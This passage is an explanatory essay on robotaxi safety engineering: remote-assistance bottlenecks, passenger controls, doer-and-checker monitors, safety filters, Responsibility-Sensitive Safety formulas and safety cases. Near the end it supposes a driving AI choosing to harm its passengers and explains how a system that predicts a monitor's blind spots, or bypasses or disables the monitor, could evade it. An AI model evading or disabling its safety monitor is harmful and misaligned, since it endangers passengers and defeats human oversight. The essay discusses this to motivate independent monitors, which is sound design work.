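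A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a rise in requests for help can stop much of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote staff, each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and a car stands still until it gets its answer. The staff can handle 80 requests a minute. On a normal day each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so only about 20 cars are waiting at any moment. Now suppose the signals fail and each car needs help after 5 minutes of driving. The staff need 10 minutes to serve all 800 cars once, so each car spends 5 minutes driving and 5 minutes waiting. At any moment half the fleet, or 400 cars, is stopped in the road. Doubling the staff would reduce that to about 70.

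This is a common-cause failure that affects a whole fleet. One car that needs advice can wait for it safely, but an outage leaves hundreds of cars needing advice from the same people at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). He also thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the outage began, Newsday reports. His diagnosis is fair but incomplete, because the staff became a bottleneck when the software made the cars stop and request advice.

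SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge had also delayed its hotline for police and firefighters. The delay matters because an officer can't drive a stalled Waymo away until an agent switches it to manual mode. SFMTA (2026), the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that the effect on emergency services was difficult to measure. It wanted emergency-planning requirements to grow with a company's fleet size. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded again on 4 July 2026, this time in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

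On 17 November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego and became stranded. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents. The entry relies on press reports, none of which mentions a collision with a train.

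By then, breaking the gate was far better than staying where it was. The car's mistake was entering the crossing without a clear way off it. According to Waymo's safety plan, the company designs its cars to avoid stopping on rail tracks, even in heavy, slow traffic. To do this, a car has to wait before the tracks until there is room for it on the other side.

San Diego's transit agency had protested against Waymo's expansion earlier in the year, warning of blocked trolley tracks and citing the San Francisco outage. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles judges whether the cars can drive safely. They approved the plan in August (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). After the November incident, local transport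 officials again asked for more control over where driverless cars operate (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, staff outside the car send it information or advice, and it continues to drive itself. In remote driving, they steer and brake the car over a radio link.

Waymo's remote staff mainly advise the car rather than drive it. They look through its cameras, answer its questions and can help it route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn. The company says this help usually takes seconds, and in everyday driving the car can proceed by itself after most requests. An agent can move the car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as getting it from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only at very low speed over a very short distance. Tesla allows its remote operators to take direct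 control in rare cases.

Passengers can find it frustrating that support staff help only indirectly, by advising the car. *Self-driving Waymo stops in the middle of traffic in viral video* describes an earlier incident in which riders called support to report that they were blocking a trolley. The agent said the team could "provide suggestions to the car", while the trolley's operator got out and tried to wave the car away.

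Remote driving would give the agent more power, but the connection can fail. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks its automated system cannot handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control of the car, and the automated system can't be relied on to stop it safely because it was never designed for such a place. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car can still perform a minimal risk maneuver unaided.

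A remote operator can't guide the car if its computers have failed, because the camera images the operator sees and the instructions the operator sends back both pass through the car's computers and radio. A separate brake controller may still stop the car, but without the operator's advice. The remote staff can then send a tow truck, call the emergency services or order the passengers another car.

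### What a passenger can do

A Waymo passenger can press "Pull over" on the car's screen or in the phone app. The car confirms the request by sound and on the screen, then looks for a safe spot to let the passenger out. The passenger can cancel the request. Another button calls Rider Support, which typically answers within 60 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. The app can also dial 911, the US emergency number, and in some emergencies the screen offers buttons to report an urgent need for help or sound the horn.

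None of the controls in Waymo's plan stops the car immediately. "Pull over" is a request to the software driving the car, so it works well for a passenger who feels ill but may fail when the software is the problem. One passenger reported being stuck in a Waymo as it drove through a closed construction zone, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel, but the company tells riders not to touch any of the driving controls. Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no brake pedal.

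The doors are a useful exit only when the car has stopped and it is safe to step out. Zoox's backup batteries can open the doors after a power failure. Waymo's cars sound an alert if a cyclist or another road user is approaching as a rider opens the door. But on a motorway, the passenger may be safer inside than on foot among fast traffic.

Sometimes a passenger needs the car to move. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. Under Waymo's safety plan, if the car detects tampering with its outside sensors, its security controls bring it to a safe stop, or keep it stopped, until it is safe to proceed. This is reasonable for a car that may no longer sense its surroundings properly, but it may make an attack worse, because an attacker could hold the car in place by interfering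 with a sensor.

### Should there be a hard stop button?

A hard stop button would brake the car immediately, without requiring approval from the driving software. It could help when a passenger notices a hazard the software has missed, such as a closed road, floodwater or a person under the car. If the button were wired to an independent brake controller, it would work even when the main computer had frozen or was wrong with high confidence. It would also give some control back to passengers, who otherwise have none. California's minimum requirements for a passenger safety plan, as CPUC lists them, include a way to contact the company during the ride but no control that stops the car.

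The main objection is that an immediate stop may be more dangerous than whatever alarmed the passenger. The car could stop in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. People would also press the button by accident, in panic or as a joke. Waymo was providing more than 450,000 rides a week in January 2026. If passengers pressed the button needlessly on one ride in 10,000, its cars would make about 45 unplanned stops in traffic every week. In a shared ride, one passenger could use the button to strand another.

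On many modern trains, the driver can delay the stop after a passenger pulls the alarm, so that the train does not halt in a tunnel or on a bridge. A driverless car has no driver to make that decision, and letting the main software make it would defeat the purpose of a passenger stop button.

As a compromise, the independent brake controller could stop the car differently depending on its speed. On a city street, it could brake firmly but not violently, with the hazard lights on. At 3 metres per second squared, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour would stop in about 5 seconds and 32 metres, which gives a following driver a reasonable chance to react. On a motorway, the first press of the button could signal the car to pull onto the shoulder, and the controller could brake in lane if the car did not start to do so within a few seconds. Passengers could still misuse the button, and it could still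 stop a car on a railway crossing unless the controller had its own map of crossings. But the case for the button is strong on city streets, where a needless stop is usually just a nuisance and a car that does not respond to its passenger may be heading into danger.

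## How can a learned driving system be kept within safe limits?

Backup hardware and automatic stops help when a car detects that something has gone wrong. But a neural network can steer a car into danger while every part works as designed, leaving no fault to detect.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the crash to software that, at speeds over 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour, could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do. The recall involved only the software.

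The European rules class such misjudgments under operational safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, uses the term nominal safety.

### Why nobody can prove how a network will drive

In conventional software, an engineer can find the line that makes the car brake and check whether it is right. A neural network instead has millions or billions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "stop for pedestrians". Mathematicians can prove that a small network behaves correctly for every input in some range, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that these proofs take too much computation for the large networks in modern driving systems.

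Test driving would take too long to show that a learned driving system is safe enough, as it would for hardware failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and suggest that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles. Waymo had driven a little over 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, less than 1 percent of that distance. Even a record of 30 billion miles without a fatal accident could not distinguish a car that causes one per billion hours on average from a car that never causes any, because the first car has about a 37 percent chance of achieving that record. Testing would also have to start again after any change to the planning software.

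Simulators can cover such distances cheaply, but somebody has to show that they are realistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that is accurate for one version of the driving software may be wrong for the next. If the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers but not the simulated ones, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

### From separate modules to vision-language-action models

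How much an engineer can check depends on how the driving system is built. In a modular design, which has a separate program for each step from perception to control, engineers can test each program alone. The planner usually contains handwritten rules, such as one that makes the car wait if the route calls for a left turn and the light is red. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that such rules often fail in complex or rare situations.

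An end-to-end design uses one network for everything from sensing to control. The network learns by imitating recorded driving, or by trial and error with rewards for driving well. It can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, but Hu and colleagues find that its decisions are hard to interpret and that it remains fragile in situations that are rare in its training data.

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end design built around a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images. An added component, the action head, converts the model's internal representation of the scene into a path. This design gives the car some general knowledge and lets it follow instructions in ordinary language and give reasons for what it does. Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-weight model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes a short explanation at each step and then plans the next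 6.4 seconds of driving. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has put a vision-language-action model into customers' cars.

Large models of this kind can be too slow to control a car alone, so some companies combine them with faster systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a slow one, trained with Google's Gemini model, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the slow component can prompt the car to turn around. Waymo trains the system end to end but also has it produce an explicit description of objects and lanes, which other software can check. NVIDIA sells a platform that pairs Alpamayo with a conventional perception and planning system, which the company describes as safety-certified.

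Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, sees a risk in competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems. He told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors' approach, but he is right about the difference from a chatbot, whose user can reject a bad answer. A car may have acted on a bad plan before anyone sees it.

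### A doer and a checker

Since engineers cannot prove that the network is safe, they can put something they can verify between the network and the wheels. This is the idea of the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to a need to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

- A complex, high-performance system proposes what to do.
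- A safety monitor checks the proposal and either accepts or rejects it.
- A simple fallback controller takes over when the monitor rejects the proposal.

Engineers also call the complex system the doer and the monitor the checker. Bansal and colleagues add a step in which the monitor signals to the planner which limit its plan broke, and the planner makes a new plan. If that plan also breaks a limit, the fallback takes over.

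This provably works if the monitor never accepts an unsafe action, the car starts in a state from which the fallback has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such state. Every command that reaches the wheels is then either a proposal that passed the check or the fallback's safe action. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex system works, so a carmaker can replace a modular planner with a vision-language-action model without redoing it.

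Bansal and colleagues build on a monitor that uses lidar and plain geometry. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. As an invented example, suppose k is 0.01 and b is 10 centimetres. The monitor is then certain to detect an object 50 centimetres high from 40 metres away, but an object 30 centimetres high only from 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres from about 50 kilometres an hour, ignoring reaction time. The car must drive no faster than that to guarantee that it will not hit the lower object, even if its main network can detect the object from farther away.

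Companies have adopted the doer and checker design, but they haven't always kept the checker simple. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that examines every path the company's driving model proposes. The layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic law, but it is also "AI-based". It can probably judge far more situations than a geometric rule could, but its engineers can't prove it correct as they could a short formula. Zoox also has a collision checker that can veto a planned path, according to The Next Web (2026).

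*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a complement to other methods, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be fully verified. Testing shows how the network tends to fail and where to set the monitor's thresholds, and verification supplies the limits that the monitor enforces.

### Safety filters

A monitor has to act before a crash is imminent, while the car can still avoid it. To do this, it keeps the car inside a control-invariant set, a set of states in which a safe action is always available. Software that does this is called a safety filter. Zheng and colleagues describe two main types. A switching filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged until the car nears the edge of the set, then switches to a backup such as emergency braking. A minimally invasive filter changes the planner's command by the smallest amount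 that keeps the car within its limits.

The filter can calculate the smallest change with a control barrier function, a formula that gives the car's safety margin as a single number. The margin must stay at zero or above, and the filter limits how fast it may shrink. If the margin is B now, it must be at least (1 − γ)B at the next check, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck 50 metres ahead and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is 10 metres. The filter checks ten times a second, and γ is 0.2, so the margin may shrink by at most a fifth between checks. If the planner holds its speed, the margin falls to 8 metres by the next check, the lowest value allowed. The margin may then fall only to 6.4 metres, but holding the same speed would reduce it to 6, so the filter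 overrides the planner and brakes at about 1 metre per second squared. As the margin shrinks further, the braking increases towards 5. A switching filter with a threshold of 2 metres would let the planner hold its speed for longer, but would then have to brake at the full 5.

Finding the right set of safe states is harder than keeping the car within it. One method calculates the largest set in which the car can stay safe even if everyone else behaves in the worst possible way, but exact calculation becomes impractical once a problem has about five or more dimensions. Two cars, each with a position, speed and heading, exceed that. Designers can use a smaller set that is easier to calculate, but the car then has to avoid some states that are safe.

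The guarantee also depends on the filter's model of the car and the road. If the filter's calculations use a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared but ice allows only 2, the car will need twice the calculated distance to stop. Zheng and colleagues mention that a network may never learn to avoid mistakes if a filter corrects them during training.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns careful driving into formulas that a monitor can check. It starts from five rules:

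1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Never insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

For the first rule, the minimum safe gap to the car in front is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

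- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

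The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term, which is subtracted, is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres before it starts braking, by which time it is travelling at 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is about two seconds of driving at 20 metres per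 second.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would need to be 65 metres. If the rear car could reliably brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, about 13 metres would be enough. Very cautious values make the car leave such large gaps that it obstructs traffic, while optimistic ones make the guarantee fail more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, because these values determine what a driver may reasonably assume about everyone else.

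When the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time has passed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

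RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This protects passengers less than it may seem to, because they can still be hurt in a crash that was someone else's fault. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it.

### When the monitor misses the same thing

The speeds and the gap in the formula come from the car's perception software. If that software misses a truck, an RSS monitor that uses the same software has no gap to check and will approve the path into the truck.

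Bansal and colleagues show mathematically how shared perception weakens the guarantee. Suppose the main obstacle detector and the checker both rely on the same early processing step, and that step and the main detector have failed. The chance that a bad plan gets through is f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the chance that the main detector's failure spoils the plan and f₃ is the chance that the early step's failure also corrupts the checker. With invented values of 0.9 and 0.5, that is 45 percent. In their model, the chance is zero if the checker does not use the shared step.

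The checker does use one output of the main network, the lane positions, because in this system that output does not feed into obstacle detection. The guarantee still assumes that all the sensors work. Both halves of the system use lidar, so a failed lidar could affect both.

It is unclear how far this problem applies to Waymo. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that the same model that generates the car's path also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, one perception error could make both the path and the check wrong. If it also uses its own analysis of the sensor data, the risk is much smaller. Zoox's design is better on this point because its checker has its own perception system, though two perception systems can still share blind spots.

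### Needless braking

A monitor can avoid almost every collision by stopping the car at the slightest doubt, but a car that keeps stopping is of little use and can cause crashes behind it. Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off in a driving simulator with clear weather and no other traffic. They made the main network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each test ten times.

When the network drove without a monitor, the car hit an obstacle in its own lane every time. Adding a monitor prevented all of these collisions. In another test, the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it was close but harmless. The car completed all ten drives without a monitor, but only one with the older monitor, which could respond only with a full stop. The new monitor used lane positions to distinguish an obstacle ahead from one beside the car, so it often just eased off the accelerator, and the car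 completed seven drives.

However, the improvement makes the monitor more likely to let a bad plan through if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Neither version guarantees safety around obstacles that approach the car or cross its path, so the proof does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The guarantee suits a motorway with separated carriageways much better than a city street.

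### Situations without a rule

Engineers can write a formula for distance fairly easily, but writing one for whether a scene makes sense is much harder. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes (NHTSA, 2026). A monitor that checks only for solid obstacles may allow a car to drive into smoke, and it would also approve the clear lane beside a burning vehicle.

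*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap. Most monitors check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the car can still complete its trip. A car may meet no obstacles and still head into a restricted area or use up the charge it needs to finish.

Vision-language-action models allow another kind of check because they produce written explanations of their driving. If the model writes "change lane left" and plans a path into the kerb, a monitor could detect the mismatch. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this on 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, using scenes chosen for variety. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for following another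 vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the model's path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. But checking for mismatches would miss those two unsafe paths, and the automatic monitors also raised many false alarms. The explanations may also be rationalisations that had little to do with how the model chose its path.

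### Training the network to override an instruction

Designers can also train the driving network itself to recognise when an instruction is unsafe. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of vision-language-action models, which have no separate rule-based planner to check an instruction against the scene. An inattentive passenger might tell the car to change lanes when another vehicle is alongside, or someone might give a harmful instruction on purpose.

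SafeDriveVLA chooses one of three modes before it plans a path. In strict mode it carries out the instruction, in cautious mode it follows the instruction while yielding to hazards, and in fallback mode it overrides the instruction. A second network, the world model, helps it choose by predicting how the scene would develop over the next 2.5 seconds if the car obeyed. In one simulated drive, the instruction was to stay in lane at 8 metres per second "ignoring other factors". The car complied at first, then detected an obstacle, switched to fallback mode, slowed to 3.4 metres per second and steered around it.

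Xie and colleagues ran 150 simulated routes in which the driving model received an unsafe instruction at a critical moment. The best version of an earlier model, SimLingo, had 60 collisions and 61 traffic violations, while SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions and 9 violations. Another version of SimLingo, prompted to prioritize following instructions, had 166 collisions.

The comparison with SimLingo makes the new components look more effective against collisions than they were. Xie and colleagues also tested their own model without the modes or the world model, and it had 46 collisions:

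| Version | Collisions | Traffic violations | Safe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without modes or world model | 46 | 47 | 55.1% |
| With modes | 40 | 10 | 59.8% |
| With modes and world model | 38 | 9 | 83.0% |

The two additions account for 8 of the 22 collisions avoided, and other differences between the models account for the rest. The modes mainly prevented traffic violations. The world model helped mainly by making the car much more likely to follow safe instructions. This matters because a car that ignores every instruction would also look safe in the unsafe-instruction test.

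Thirty-eight collisions on 150 routes is far too many for a real car, even though the routes were designed to be dangerous. The model also kept poorly to requested speeds, with an average error of 4.28 metres per second. Its world model can make wrong predictions, and Xie and colleagues state that its choice of mode is not formally guaranteed to be safe. Such training reduces bad proposals, but the car still needs a separate monitor to catch the rest.

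### How makers argue that a car is safe enough

No single proof or test covers the whole car, so makers have to combine many kinds of evidence. Three other standards guide this work alongside ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions.

ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", the field concerned with hazards that arise without a malfunction. Makers following it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a pale trailer, that expose a weakness in the design. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car drives. They search for unknown ones through testing, and try to show that few enough remain.

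ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers how to choose and label training data, test trained models and monitor their performance after release. For instance, a maker whose cars drive at night should be able to show that the training data includes enough pedestrians in the dark.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For example, a developer might claim that the car will not hit a stationary vehicle, and argue that the planner nearly always avoids one and an independent monitor catches the exceptions. The evidence might be test results for the planner, a proof for the monitor, and an analysis showing that the two do not share a sensor. The standard is valuable because it makes assumptions explicit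 enough for others to challenge. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a design.

Zoox published the framework for its safety case in 2026. The company estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares the results with human driving on roads with similar speeds. It updates the estimate before every safety-relevant change to its software, vehicles or operations. Much of the evidence comes from simulations that search for the conditions most likely to cause a crash. Zoox weights each result by how often its fleet encounters those conditions. For example, if a situation led to a crash in 1 of 200 simulated runs, and cars encountered it once every 50,000 miles, it would add one crash per 10 million miles to the estimate.

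An average like this can hide rare dangers, so Zoox also keeps a separate set of unusual scenarios in which the car must do at least as well as a human driver. The Next Web points out, however, that the company does not state the figure its fleet currently achieves. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that Zoox had 3 million miles of driving to compare with its predictions, and cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methods rather than independent certification. Three million miles can reveal a good deal about minor collisions. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 30 million miles, so Zoox's estimate for deaths must rely mainly on simulation and modelling.

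### If the driving system proposed a harmful maneuver

A well-built monitor checks what the driving system proposes to do, so it can respond to a dangerous action without identifying the cause. Suppose the system proposes to steer into a concrete wall at 50 kilometres an hour. It may have mistaken the wall for a shadow, a hacker may have altered its inputs, or its AI may have chosen to harm the passengers. In each case, the monitor detects the wall with its own sensors, calculates that the path would hit it, and has the fallback controller brake.

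The monitor provides protection only if the driving system cannot bypass it by sending commands directly to the brakes and steering, or disable it by changing its software or thresholds. Anyone who took control of the driving system could otherwise do the same. A monitor on a separate computer, with its own sensors and the ability to override commands to the brakes and steering, offers much stronger protection than one that runs as another program on the same computer.

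Even then, the monitor can reject only what its rules cover. It would stop the car from hitting a wall, but might let it drive into smoke, take its passengers to the wrong place or keep driving when they want to get out. A harmful stop is especially hard to prevent because stopping is usually the fallback. If the driving system stopped the car on a railway crossing, a monitor that checked only for obstacles ahead would not reject the stop, and a fallback controller that could only brake could not move the car off the crossing.

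A deliberate choice would also be harder to catch than a mistake. Suppose a monitor misses about 1 in 1,000 dangerous proposals when they are ordinary errors. A driving system or a hacker that could predict which proposals the monitor would miss could make only those, and the monitor might stop none of them.

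## Why do small machines often have fewer safeguards than large ones?

Cars, drones and delivery robots usually have fewer failsafes than airliners or power stations, partly because every backup, such as a safety monitor with its own computer and sensors, costs money, adds weight and drains the battery. These are smaller problems for an airliner than for a drone that fits in a backpack. However, a machine's size matters less than whether it can safely stop.

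### Four machines compared

| Machine | Independent means of control | Target failure rate | Who approves the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner (Boeing 777) | Three main flight computers and three hydraulic systems | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | An aviation authority, before it carries passengers |
| Robotaxi | At Waymo and Zoox, at least two each for steering, braking and computing | 10⁻⁸ per hour for each of the worst hazards, if the maker follows ISO 26262 | In the US, the maker certifies it; in the EU, a public authority approves it |
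| Sidewalk delivery robot | Often one, though makers publish little | No general target | No federal approval in the US; states and cities limit weight and speed |
| Small drone | Usually one flight computer and four motors, with none to spare | No general target | In the US, nobody for ordinary flights below 25 kg; in the EU, mostly the maker's own declaration |

Regulators derived the airliner target from an overall limit of one catastrophic accident caused by failing systems in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each one to 10⁻⁹ per hour. They also do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

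The car's target allows each kind of failure ten times as often as the airliner's, but a car carries fewer people. Suppose each such failure kills everyone on board, with 200 people in the airliner and two in the robotaxi. Each kind of failure could then cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in the airliner and 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the car. An individual passenger faces ten times the risk per hour in the car, even though the airliner's target allows ten times as many deaths.

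Nuclear power stations do not fit a simple ranking by size. The US nuclear regulator aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is close to the figure for a car's brakes. The nuclear goal is stricter than this comparison suggests, because it covers all causes of core damage combined, and a containment building separates a damaged core from the public.

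Small planes are evidence that regulators ask less of small machines. US guidance for light single-engine planes allowed catastrophic failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the rate allowed for airliners. Regulators reasoned in part that stricter requirements would make useful safety instruments too expensive for cheap planes.

### The cost of a backup

Suppose a spare computer, battery and set of motor controllers cost $400. They would add 40 percent to the price of a $1,000 drone, but only 8 percent to the price of a $5,000 delivery robot. A robotaxi needs larger and more expensive backups, but it earns fares to pay for them.

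Waymo's latest driving equipment should add less than $20,000 to the cost of each vehicle, according to Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides*. Over five years, $20,000 comes to about $1.10 per hour of driving for a robotaxi that works ten hours a day, and about $11 per hour for a private car driven one hour a day. A company selling driverless cars to the public therefore has a stronger reason to leave equipment out. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised to sell the Cybercab for under $30,000, WardsAuto reports, and $20,000 of equipment would add at least two-thirds to that price.

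Weight is a bigger problem for drones than for cars. With the same rotors, the power a drone needs to hover is proportional to its weight^1.5. If backup parts make it 20 percent heavier, it needs about 31 percent more power, and a 30-minute flight shrinks to about 23 minutes. A delivery robot's wheels can carry the extra weight, but a second computer running all day still drains its small battery.

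### Stopping and staying up

A delivery robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour can stop within 70 centimetres, even if it brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, so a brake that clamps shut when the power fails is enough backup for most faults. A robotaxi needs its steering and brakes for longer after a fault, but usually for less than about a minute.

A twin-engine airliner over an ocean may be three hours from the nearest runway. In the earlier example of two steering channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, a car that stops within a minute after the first failure would lose both channels about 3 × 10⁻¹² times per hour. An airliner that has to fly on for three hours depends on the second channel for 180 times as long, so it would lose both about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. That only just meets the airliner target, even without counting events that disable both channels together. A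 third channel is therefore much more valuable in an airliner than in a car.

Nuclear reactors can't simply stop either. Just after the chain reaction ends, the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, about 200 megawatts in a large reactor. Cooling systems have to remove that heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators that powered their cooling.

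Unlike other small machines, small drones can't fail safely by shutting off, because they would fall. If one motor on an ordinary four-rotor drone fails, the remaining three push unevenly, and a standard flight computer can't keep the drone level. Designers can add rotors or a parachute, but both add weight. Most small drones have neither, so people below are protected mainly by the drone's low weight.

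### How much energy the machine carries

A machine with less energy usually does less harm. A machine's kinetic energy in joules is ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. A 50-kilogram robot at 6 kilometres an hour has about 70 joules. A 2,000-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules, almost 2,800 times as much. A 70-tonne airliner at cruising speed and height has more than 9 billion joules, about four-fifths of which comes from its height.

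Some rules set limits based on impact energy. The US allows one class of small drone to fly over people if a collision would injure them no more severely than a rigid object striking with about 15 joules. The limit is about 34 joules for another class, which has tighter restrictions on where it may fly.

The delivery robot's 70 joules exceed both limits, but energy alone is a rough guide to injury. At walking pace, a 50-kilogram robot will probably just shove a healthy adult, though the same shove could break an elderly person's hip. A 1-kilogram drone carries 70 joules at about 43 kilometres an hour, and its small, hard body concentrates the blow. A drone hovering 50 metres up has about 490 joules of potential energy, seven times the energy of the moving robot, although air resistance removes some of that during a fall.

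A small machine that carries a person should not have fewer safeguards, because its passenger is just as fragile as one in a bus. In some crashes, a small vehicle needs more protection. If a 1,000-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car meet head-on at 50 kilometres an hour each and crumple together, the heavier car's speed changes by about 33 kilometres an hour and the lighter car's by about 67. Much of the case for fewer safeguards on small machines therefore applies to robots that carry groceries but not to two-seat robotaxis.

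A software fault shared by many cars can do more harm than the energy of one car suggests. If a defect causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 hours of driving, a car driven ten hours a day will have one every 27 years on average, while a fleet of 4,000 such cars will have one every two and a half days.

Larger fleets will also make the present hardware targets look weak. The International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each ran for ten hours a day and only just met the 10⁻⁸ limit, a single type of hazard would cause between 26 and 110 dangerous failures a year. The car industry may have to move towards the target used for airliners as fleets grow, even though each car stays the same size.

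### Cheaper robotaxis

Waymo's previous generation of equipment had 29 cameras and five lidars. The current one has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which Electrek counts as a 42 percent cut in sensors, and it costs less than half as much.

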